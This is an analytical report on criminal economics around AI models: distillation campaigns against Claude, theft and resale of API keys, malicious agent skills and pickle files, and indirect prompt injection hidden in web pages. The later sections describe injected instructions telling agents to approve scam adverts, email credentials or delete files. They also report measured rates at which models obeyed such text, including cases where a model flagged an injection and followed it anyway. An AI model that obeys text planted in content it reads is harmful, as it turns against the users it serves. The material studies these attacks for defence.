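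### How one model learns from another

To distil one model (the teacher) into another (the student), a developer first chooses prompts that call for the ability it wants, such as repairing faulty code. It sends them to the teacher, discards the bad answers (with code, by running it) and trains the student on the rest. If x is a prompt and y₁, y₂, …, y_T are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's parameters θ to reduce

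loss = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p_θ is the probability that the student gives to each token after seeing the prompt and the tokens before it. As the loss falls, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. With enough examples it also improves on prompts the teacher never answered. The developer doesn't need the teacher's parameters, and the student can have a different size and design.

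A developer can also use Claude as the teacher in reinforcement learning, having it write tasks or score the student's attempts against a list of criteria. The student attempts each task many times, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

Developers who copy a model particularly want the reasoning it writes before its final answer. On a hard problem, the reasoning lets the student model imitate the steps that lead to the answer, not just the answer itself.

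### What the three companies wanted

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use and coordination of tools |

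Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Raff and colleagues had argued that a copy always stays behind the original, but MiniMax could narrow the gap cheaply because it had already paid for the accounts and software.

They argue that copying a translation service requires repeating the attack for every pair of languages, but this also applies less to general-purpose models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in the company's own experiments, a distilled model also improved in subjects that the collected exchanges barely covered.

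Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. Details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests matched its published product plans.

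This is good evidence of who sent the requests, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic hasn't published the records. Anthropic also competes with these companies and uses the case to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. Anthropic's figures don't show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from Claude. The closest evidence is its statement that distillation produced significant gains in its own tests with fewer exchanges than the companies had collected.

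### Replacing accounts faster than Anthropic bans them

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it from proxy services. These services spread requests over many accounts, some with Anthropic and some with cloud companies that also offer Claude. When Anthropic bans an account, the service replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

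In February, the accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each. A single request, such as one for expert data analysis, looks harmless. Anthropic found the campaigns by noticing tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

A proxy service can spread its fixed cost over several customers. According to Anthropic, some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second. Banning an account therefore adds a small cost per target but doesn't destroy the investment in the attack.

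### The price of 16 million exchanges

Anthropic gives no token counts, so any cost estimate depends on how long the exchanges were, and the lengths in the table are assumptions. At the start of 2026, Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and $5 and $25 for the more capable Opus 4.5.

| Assumed exchange | Input tokens | Output tokens | 16 million on Sonnet | 16 million on Opus |
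|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 1,000 | 1,000 | $0.29 million | $0.48 million |
| Long reasoning | 1,000 | 5,000 | $1.25 million | $2.08 million |
| One step by an agent | 20,000 | 2,000 | $1.44 million | $2.40 million |

The companies may have paid less. Proxy services sometimes use stolen credit cards, and the companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI.

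Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. A company that copies Claude through distillation still has to pay to build a capable student model, so it saves mainly on the examples for later training. If an expert earning $50 an hour took 20 minutes to write a worked solution, each one would cost about $17, and 16 million would cost $267 million. A long answer from Claude Sonnet would cost about 8 cents. A developer could also generate examples with its own model and keep the correct ones, which is cheap but works badly for problems the model can't yet solve.

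DeepSeek said in December 2024 that training its V3 model had cost $5.6 million. The NSA, CISA and FBI call this figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek acquired through distillation. But at 8 cents each, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would have cost only $12,000. The agencies' objection makes more sense if they mean what the data would have cost to produce independently, or if DeepSeek took far more data from other companies.

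The dates in the advisory are also inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Most of the models on the list didn't exist when DeepSeek published the $5.6 million figure.

### Larger campaigns and cheaper data

In June 2026 Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's AI lab, Qwen, had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic gave much higher figures in September, when it accused seven Chinese companies. The two sets of figures cover different periods, so the daily averages are easier to compare than the totals.

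| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba mainly wanted the reasoning of two Opus models and used it to train several versions of Qwen. If its exchanges resembled the long reasoning in the cost table, they would have cost about $20 million at the Opus price. On its busiest days, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests from more than 3,500 accounts, so each account averaged about one request every 100 seconds.

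Some of these exchanges did not produce answers for a student model to copy. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, and Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up reasoning it had already collected. The totals are therefore a better measure of how heavily the companies used Claude than of how much they copied.

The companies also found cheaper ways to get prompts and answers. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from users of its own model, Kimi, to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The users supplied realistic prompts for free, and any who paid for Kimi helped cover the cost of Claude. DeepSeek did the same with selected users. Xiaomi saved its users' conversations with its own model, then sent them to Claude to create training data.

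Forwarding requests puts customers' secrets at risk. DeepSeek sent Anthropic working credentials for a Russian government database. Moonshot forwarded surveillance footage from someone Anthropic assessed was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. A company that depends on the trust of such customers has more to lose from being exposed than an anonymous proxy service does.

Companies can also buy the data. Some proxy services save their users' conversations with Claude and sell them, and SenseTime bought such transcripts through data vendors. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company that had no obvious link to MiniMax. The service offers only models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created it to collect conversations. If so, customers were paying MiniMax while supplying the data it wanted, and MiniMax may have collected each exchange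 at no net cost, or even at a profit.

### Making the copy worse

As well as banning accounts, Anthropic now tries to make each exchange less useful to people copying Claude. Claude summarises its reasoning before responding, which gives a model trained on its output less to learn from. Users of suspicious accounts have to prove their identity.

One company tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's full reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. At 8 cents a request, such a search would cost less than $1,000. A defence that fails only occasionally can therefore still fail at scale if the provider doesn't quickly block the techniques that work.

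Safeguards can also lead attackers to switch to other models. Zhipu wanted cybersecurity skills from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up when its protections spoiled the results. Its employees instead got training data from an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they thought the safeguards were weaker. This fits the idea that attackers weigh an attack against the next-best use of their effort.

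The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. This would lower the quality of the student model without revealing which accounts the provider had identified. The method depends on accurate detection, because a legitimate customer mistaken for a distiller would also get worse answers.

### Breach of contract or theft

Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method, but objects that the companies evaded its regional restrictions and broke its terms of service. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts on X pointed out that a model's output isn't copyrighted, and that some called the US government's accusations "political" or "reckless". Breach of contract is a separate legal claim from theft of intellectual property, and the lack of copyright in a model's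 output doesn't excuse opening an account with a stolen card.

Critics also noted that AI companies had trained on other people's work without permission. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit against the three Chinese companies when it accused them in February.

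Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by then. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. Tian said the whole industry used distillation and that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors.

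Moonshot has denied one specific accusation, made in July by the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that it had distilled Fable 5 on a large scale. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's answers had gone into Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. A Moonshot employee joked that the company must have trained K3 in 15 days, the time between the two models' public releases. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (Li, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with companies, had already said that K3's improvement came from a new design. The Chinese government also rejected the accusation and said China's AI industry had made its progress independently, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026).

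Fifteen days is too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but a developer could add another model's answers in the last stage of training. American accounts also differ. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot extracted significant Fable 5 data for K3. In the same month, Anthropic said Moonshot's forwarded requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, and the only attempt on Fable it described was Zhipu's. The evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude is therefore stronger than the evidence that it built K3 from Fable.

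### The American government's response

Other American companies have reported similar campaigns. In February OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy website. Google also reported attempts to copy the abilities of its Gemini model.

The advisory from the three security agencies followed in September. It names six companies, says the Chinese government probably knew of their campaigns, and advises American developers to share information with cloud companies and each other. Sharing information would help because the distillers spread their requests over many providers, so each provider sees only part of a campaign.

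Congress has considered a stronger measure. In June, Fortune (2026) described a bill that would broaden export controls and fill the gap left when President Trump withdrew an earlier framework for restricting Chinese access to American cloud computing and model parameters. Controls on chips could also limit distillation itself, as Anthropic argues, because a company needs computing power to train the student model. But they would do little to stop a company from collecting the answers used for training.

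### Recovering exact parameters

Distillation produces a model that behaves like the original. Researchers have also recovered some of a commercial model's actual parameters by querying it, though only a small part. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited the last step of a language model's calculation, in which

z = W × h

Here h is a list of d numbers that represents the text so far, W is a table of parameters, and z contains a score for every token the model could write next. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but every z depends on only d numbers. The researchers could work out d by collecting more than d sets of scores and counting how many were linearly independent. The same data gave them W, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

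"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" recovered the whole final layer, W, of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. The models were Ada and Babbage, which have hidden dimensions, d, of 1,024 and 2,048. The paper estimated that recovering the same layer of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. The attack needed detailed information about token probabilities, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make it harder.

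A competitor could learn something about a model's design from its hidden dimension, d, but the final layer's weights, W, can't be used to answer questions without the layers before them. Distillation costs thousands of times more than extracting d and W, but it gives the competitor a model it can sell. Anyone who wants an exact copy would still have to break into the developer's computers or persuade an employee to steal it.

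### Why criminals have little use for a copy

The accused companies already had student models, engineers, chips and customers. A criminal would have to pay for all of these before earning anything from a distilled model.

Running a large model is expensive even if the parameters are free. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. An operator would need at least ten Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold them. K3 divides part of its network into 896 sections and uses only 16 for each token, which reduces the calculation, but the operator still has to store the others.

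A criminal would also struggle to find customers. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, told Fortune that businesses don't yet trust the cheaper Chinese models. They would have even less reason to trust an anonymous seller with their documents and code.

Criminals could use a distilled model themselves, for instance to write phishing emails, but its value to them would be only what it adds over the best free model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model such as K3, which in July became the first open-weight model to top a public ranking for building web interfaces, ahead of many closed models. If a distilled model would bring in $100,000 a year and a free one $90,000, distillation would be worth $10,000 a year, while 16 million long answers from Sonnet would cost more than $1 million.

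Criminals may benefit from distillation that somebody else has paid for, because they can wait for a company to release a distilled model's parameters. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, and that releasing the parameters spreads their abilities further.

An exact copy of an unreleased model could be worth much more. A thief might sell it to a rival or a government, or demand money for not publishing it, without having to run it. But stealing it would take a conventional break-in, and selling it would mean finding one of very few buyers without attracting the police.

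Distillation creates work for criminals who supply access to Claude. Anthropic says proxy services open accounts with stolen cards and use access keys stolen from legitimate customers. Anyone who steals a working key can resell access to Claude immediately, without having to copy the model.

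## Stealing access to models instead of attacking them

A program that uses a commercial model sends an API key with every request. The key is a secret string that identifies a customer's account, and the provider charges that account for every token the model reads or writes. Anyone who steals the key can use the model at the customer's expense, which security companies call *LLMjacking*. The thief doesn't have to fool the model or learn how it works, because a request with a valid key looks like any other customer's request.

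In May 2024, Sysdig, a cloud security software company, described an early case. Thieves broke into a server through a flaw, known since 2021, in a toolkit for building websites. They copied cloud credentials from the server and used them to try to reach Claude on the owner's account. Sysdig concluded they intended to sell the access to other criminals.

### From a leaked key to a subscription

By 2026, criminals were specialising in different parts of this trade. *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published by Google Threat Intelligence Group in November 2026, covers break-ins that Mandiant investigated that year.

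Some thieves look for access keys that programmers have left in code published on GitHub, a site for sharing software. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes a group that collected companies' keys there. Other thieves steal credentials for a company's whole cloud account, which can let them create new keys. One group set up a page that looked like the entrance to a community of AI users and asked visitors to paste in an access token from the real AI service. The token let the thieves in without a password or a second factor.

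The group that searched GitHub tested each key by requesting a single token of output from the model. Each test costs the victim a tiny fraction of a cent. According to David, the victim's security tools didn't detect the test.

A thief who controls a whole cloud account can also switch on AI services. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports several cases in which the victim had never used these services, so a company can get a large AI bill without using AI. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes a thief who chose expensive models and kept creating and deleting accounts to get around request limits. The thief watched the cloud company's billing page to see how much the victim owed.

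Operators whom Google calls "LLM Mixers" then pool many stolen keys behind one web address. Their software sends each customer's request through one of the keys, measures the customer's usage, and hides where the request came from. If a key stops working, the operator can switch to another.

Finally, the operators sell subscriptions. One service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, and Google believes it runs on stolen keys. Sugue reports that a service charging this price left one company with almost $1 million in model costs. In one case a thief made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or over 17 a second. At the Claude prices given earlier, these requests would cost $9,000 if each were a short answer from Sonnet, and $75,000 if each were one step of an agent running on Opus.

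Some companies leave their model servers open to the internet, so thieves can use them without a key. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, set up decoy open servers for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days. SecurityWeek describes one operation in which bots searched for open servers, a second system tested them within two to eight hours, and a marketplace sold access to more than 30 models for cryptocurrency or PayPal payments. The decoys attracted several groups, so the 35,000 sessions don't measure the marketplace's business, nor do they show how many real companies lost anything.

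### What the victims lose and the thieves earn

The account holder receives the bill, which can grow quickly.

| Source | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sysdig, May 2024 | Over $46,000 a day | Estimate of the cost if nobody noticed |
| Sysdig, September 2024 | Over $100,000 a day | Estimate for the most expensive models |
| MSSP Alert, on a Sysdig case | $30,000 in three hours | One victim's bill |
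| Mandiant, 2026 | Over $100,000 in a day | Charges in individual cases |
| Mandiant, 2026 | Up to $1 million in total | Charges before the victim cut off access |

The Mandiant figures come from Muncaster (2026), *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. All the figures in the table come from companies that sell security products or services, and Google also sells cloud computing and AI models. The bills are better evidence than the estimates, but they come from cases serious enough to investigate or publicise, so the typical loss is probably much smaller.

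A thief earns far less than the victim loses. If the service that ran up almost $1 million had 500 customers who each paid for one month, it would have taken in $30,000, or about 3 cents for every dollar charged to the victim. An honest reseller would be ruined by selling at that discount, but a thief can still profit because they don't pay for the model.

Stolen model access is simpler to turn into cash than a stolen bank password, because the reseller doesn't need money mules. A provider can cancel a stolen key, but by then the reseller's customers have received their answers. The reseller collects many small payments from people who know, or might suspect, that the access is stolen, and so have little reason to complain to the police.

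Thieves who break into cloud accounts have long used them to mine cryptocurrency, a practice called cryptojacking. Muncaster reports that Google expects them to favour LLMjacking in future. Under Allodi and colleagues' theory of the work-averse attacker, the switch should be easy, because thieves can break in the same way and only have to change how they use the account.

### The customers for stolen access

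Some buyers want a cheaper subscription, and others can't get one. According to Sysdig, resellers' customers include people whom AI companies have banned and organisations in countries under sanctions. The proxy services that Chinese developers used to distil Claude also sometimes relied on stolen keys.

Criminals also use stolen access in other attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums. People who run such a tool don't pay for the model, and any investigation of the account leads first to the key's owner.

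Criminals also have alternatives to buying stolen keys. In its May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a free program that opens premium AI accounts, gets past the sign-up checks and immediately cancels the subscription. One hacking group linked to China tried to use it. Such cheap access limits what resellers of stolen keys can charge.

Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139 gives the most detailed public account of a reseller and its customers. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators who wrote the software, providers who adapted it and often sold it at several price levels, and users. The group found Microsoft customers' credentials in public sources. Many users wanted sexual images of celebrities, which Microsoft's service would normally refuse to make.

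According to Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025), the providers ran reverse proxies, servers that accept a customer's request and forward it to the AI service using stolen credentials. The group's software also bypassed the safety filters, and users made thousands of harmful images. Bypassing the filters made the access more valuable to these users, but the theft didn't depend on it. Microsoft identified three other users who had gained access but apparently hadn't made any images that broke its rules.

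Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024. Two months later it named four of them, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Members then began blaming each other, and some suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. One anonymous email claimed that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users, but nobody has confirmed this. Microsoft's other claims are allegations in a civil case.

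The case shows that resellers run some risk of exposure, so L isn't zero. Microsoft sued under American laws against computer fraud and racketeering, among others, and said it was preparing to refer people to the police. But a reseller in Iran may have little to fear from an American court, and the trade had grown by the time Google described it in 2026. The legal position is less clear for a company that distils a model through accounts it opened itself.

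### A stolen key compared with a copied model

The profit formula shows why a criminal would rather resell access to a model than copy it. Suppose a thief finds 20,000 possible keys in public code, and 1 per cent of them work. Each working key pays for $10,000 of model use before somebody cancels it, and the thief sells that use for 3 cents on the dollar. Each test costs the thief a cent, and the gateway and website cost $5,000. With L set to zero,

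profit = 20,000 × (0.01 × 0.03 × $10,000 − $0.01) − $5,000 = $54,800

These figures are invented, except for the discount, which is a rough guess. The thief breaks even with 18 working keys and needs 79 to match the $18,500 profit of the phishing campaign described earlier.

The 200 working keys in the example give the thief $2 million of model use, about the price of 16 million long answers from Claude Opus. The thief could therefore use the same keys to distil the model. The table uses the earlier assumption that a distilled model would bring in $10,000 a year more than the best free one, and it leaves out the cost of training and running the copy.

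| Plan | Income | Cost of access | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resell the stolen access | $60,000 | $5,200 | $54,800 |
| Distil the model with the stolen access | $10,000 | $5,200 | $4,800 |
| Distil the model with paid access | $10,000 | $2.08 million | −$2.07 million |

Distillation makes a huge loss if the thief pays for the answers, but a small profit, before training costs, if the thief steals them. Reselling the same access earns more than eleven times as much and brings in money as soon as the first customer subscribes. Distillation would be the better choice only if the copy earned over $60,000 a year more than a free model.

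The result depends heavily on how long a key keeps working and how much can be charged to it. Google recommends spending caps. If every victim had a cap of $500, a working key would bring the thief only $15, and the whole operation would lose $2,200. Caps offer less protection when the thief has taken over the whole cloud account and can raise them.

Criminals who want a model itself can copy its files once they have broken into the owner's systems. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that Google saw several extortion gangs steal companies' models along with prompts, source code and research. These gangs already know how to demand money for stolen files, and they can threaten to publish a model in the same way.

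### Malware with an AI label

Criminals also profit from people's interest in AI by giving ordinary malware an AI-related name. Some disguise it as a *skill*, a small package of instructions and code that adds an ability to an agent, such as reading a calendar. Users download skills from public collections, much as they download browser extensions.

The antivirus company ESET examined 900,000 skills for its report on the first half of 2026. During that period, the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000, roughly one skill in 300, and the number it considered suspicious rose from about 10,000 to over 25,000 (Palmer, 2026, *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*). ESET sells protection against such software, and its count doesn't show how many people installed the skills or lost anything. Some of the increase may also reflect growth in the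 collections of skills.

A malicious skill can copy files or install further malware. One set of tools advertised as help for security testers could also steal credentials and gain lasting control of a computer. In these cases the theft works, whichever model the agent uses, because the user has let unknown code run on a machine with valuable files. The same code would work inside a browser extension. Other skills contain instructions that override the user's request. These depend on how the model responds, so they are more like indirect prompt injection.

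An AI agent's permissions make a skill a more attractive disguise for malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group found malicious packages posing as skills for OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands and read data on its owner's computer. OpenClaw's public marketplace now automatically scans every skill and blocks those it identifies as malicious, much as app stores do with mobile apps.

Some products advertised as AI contain no AI. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a website that offered an agent to trade cryptocurrency around the clock. HP, which sells security software as well as computers, detected the campaign between April and June 2026.

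The downloaded folder contained a genuine Microsoft program renamed "Trading Agent". Windows trusted the program because Microsoft had signed it. When the victim opened it, the program loaded a malicious file from the same folder. That file started malware called Needle Stealer, which looked for any of seven cryptocurrency wallet extensions in the browser. It closed the browser and replaced the wallet with a copy. The next time the victim typed the wallet's password, the copy sent it to the thief, who could then take the money.

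The promise of an AI agent served only to attract people likely to own cryptocurrency. Herley's targeted attacker has to work out which victims are valuable, but here the victims identified themselves by downloading a trading program. The thief also did not need money mules, because nobody can simply reverse a cryptocurrency payment.

Criminals who can't write such malware can buy it. HP also caught several email campaigns that delivered Phantom Stealer, a separate program sold openly online with updates and round-the-clock customer support. Buyers share the fixed cost of developing the tool, which works whatever it is disguised as.

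Files on model-sharing sites create a similar risk. Developers often download a model's parameters from these sites, and some of the files use pickle, a data storage format from the programming language Python. A pickle file can contain instructions as well as numbers, and a program may carry out those instructions when it loads the file. An attacker can therefore upload malware as a model, and the malware can run before anyone uses the model. This attack can succeed whether or not the model itself works. Poisoning the parameters would take more effort and give the attacker less control over the victim's computer. Safer formats that store only the numbers and a description of them prevent this attack.

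### Faster and cheaper versions of old attacks

AI has also made conventional attacks easier. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's computer security adviser, reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

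The agency was describing attacks that use AI, but its finding also matters for attacks on AI, because AI is making the next-best attack more profitable. In the phishing example, costs are only $1,500, so cheaper tools alone can't raise the $18,500 profit by much. Saving time has a larger effect. If an agent lets the criminal run two campaigns in the time one used to take, the same working time earns $37,000, and an attack on a model has to earn more than that.

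The Hacker News, reporting on Google's September findings, says that one financially motivated group used a team of AI agents to collect thousands of credentials in less than six hours. Some stolen credentials give access to AI services, which criminals can use to run more agents. Sugue quotes John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, as saying that protecting these accounts would also spare other organisations "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks".

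Speed helps criminals only up to a point, because those who use the same method compete for the same victims, as in Florêncio and Herley's example of the dogs' names. If thousands of people search GitHub for keys, most will find keys that somebody else has already used up. Companies may also respond by improving their defences. Good practice would stop nearly all of what the agency saw, so if it were widely adopted, conventional attacks would bring in less money and other methods would become relatively more attractive.

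AI can also reduce the cost of attacking models, for instance by writing the evasion tool that Berlin considered expensive to engineer. This could matter for evasion, because a phisher can already profit from each page that gets through. It helps much less after a thief has planted a backdoor or recovered a list of old addresses, because the thief still needs to find someone willing to pay.

The agency's finding covers only the attacks it saw. Investigators recognise familiar methods more easily than new ones, so the agency could have missed a novel attack or mistaken it for an ordinary one. But the victims it describes had left easier ways in, and a criminal who can log in with a stolen password has little reason to develop an attack on the model.

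## Web pages that tell agents to pay

Indirect prompt injection avoids most of the technical work that makes attacks on models expensive. The attacker writes an instruction in ordinary language and puts it on a web page. If an agent that can spend money reads the page and obeys, the attacker gets the money directly, without needing a buyer or a money mule. In 2026 several security companies found such pages on the open web, but none documented an agent paying outside a test.

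### How text on a page becomes an instruction

When an agent visits a web page, software often reduces the page's code to plain text. The model receives this text, the developer's instructions and the user's request as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give the user's words priority over a web page's, but nothing in the sequence enforces this.

Saxton (2026) tested the first step in *Hidden prompts in web content*, using an invented council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants. The extraction software dropped two of them, one in a code comment and one in an image description. The other four reached the model as ordinary text, although one was in white letters on a white background and another was in a block that browsers don't display. A human visitor would have read that the service cost £52 a year, but the model's input also contained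 an instruction to tell the user that it was free.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how often models obey instructions injected into web pages. They took 100 injections from real web pages and had 13 models summarise the pages in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent.

| What the model received | Obeyed the injection | Failed to produce a summary |
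|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Page code (HTML) | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Complete server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text is the riskiest format because it removes the clues that a passage was hidden. The low rates of obedience for page code and server responses are partly misleading, since many of these inputs were too long for the models to process. Small models obeyed 8 per cent of the injections in plain text, while commercial closed models obeyed 0.6 per cent across all formats. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. The models could only write summaries, so the experiment shows how easily a page can distract them, but not how often an agent would pay.

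### Less skill than an attack on the model

An attacker can inject instructions using a web page and a few lines of styling that any web designer knows, without computing gradients or training a model. The same sentence can work on several models, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one will read the page.

The wording is also easy to copy. Khodayari and colleagues collected 15,387 injections and found that 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of them. Nearly all were instructions to the model to drop its current task and do something else. An attacker who wants better results can run a publicly available agent on the page and rewrite the text until the agent complies.

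In the profit formula, F is therefore small and c is close to zero. If the agent pays the attacker directly, s is high. The remaining variables, N and q, depend on how many agents visit the page, whether they can spend money, and whether they obey, none of which the attacker controls. The method's simplicity also helps defenders, who can block the common templates as easily as attackers can copy them.

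### Google's search of the public web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Software first picked out pages with phrases typical of injections. Gemini then judged whether the suspicious text fit the page's subject, and people checked the results. Both checks were necessary because most of the pages the software picked out were articles about prompt injection.

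| Category | What the hidden text was for |
|---|---|
| Pranks | Making the assistant change its tone |
| Guidance | Adding useful context to a summary |
| Promotion | Getting assistants to recommend the site owner's business |
| Deterrence | Keeping agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading |
| Data theft | Obtaining information from the user's system |
| Destruction | Deleting the user's files |

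None of the categories is payment fraud. According to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*, some of the data theft prompts told the agent to email credentials and internet addresses to the attacker. But Google found only a few such prompts, and the one it chose as an example was a website author's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025, and it thought the destructive prompts were unlikely to work.

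Google repeated the search on several editions of the archive and found 32 per cent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't publish the counts, so the increase could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

Google explains both the low level of attacks and their rise by cost and benefit. Attackers used to consider the method exotic and difficult, and an agent that followed an injection often couldn't carry out the harmful action reliably. Google expects more attacks, and more sophisticated ones, because more capable agents are more valuable targets and criminals can attack more cheaply by automating their own work with agents. The greater value of the targets is the more convincing reason, because writing an injection was never expensive, but agents can now do more once they follow one.

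Khodayari and colleagues provide the counts that Google left out. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million. Website operators had put four-fifths of these injections on their own sites, and fewer than 2 per cent were in comments or other posts by users. After adding pages from two other search services, the researchers sorted all the injections by purpose. More than half were meant to make the model produce rubbish. Thousands more were meant to protect personal information or copyright, or to expose bots. Only 13 were meant to extract confidential information, and nine of those targeted only the model's own instructions. The researchers had no category for payments either.

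Both searches missed a good deal. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and any page behind a login, and it contains no email or private documents. A criminal can also show the injection only to visitors that look like AI agents and serve everyone else, including the archive's crawler, a harmless page. Both searches also began with known phrases, mostly in English. A payment request that reads like a routine step in the user's task needs no such phrase, so the searches may have missed the injections most likely to make money.

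### A scam advertisement and six requests for money

Security companies also find injections by monitoring threats for their customers. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, draws on detections by Palo Alto Networks, which owns Unit 42 and sells protection against these attacks.

Its most elaborate case is a page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text instructed any AI system checking the advertisement to approve it. The scammer tried this in 24 ways, using invisible letters, several languages, encoded text and a script that assembled the instruction only after the page loaded.

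The hidden text, like a phisher's blurred logo, adds almost nothing to the cost of a page the scammer was going to publish anyway, so it is worth including even if it seldom works. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such text fooling an advertisement checker in actual use.

Most of the injections that Unit 42 detected had other purposes.

| Purpose | Share of Unit 42's detections |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant output | 28.6% |
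| Destroying data | 14.2% |
| Getting past content moderation | 9.5% |
| Keeping AI systems away from a page | 8.1% |
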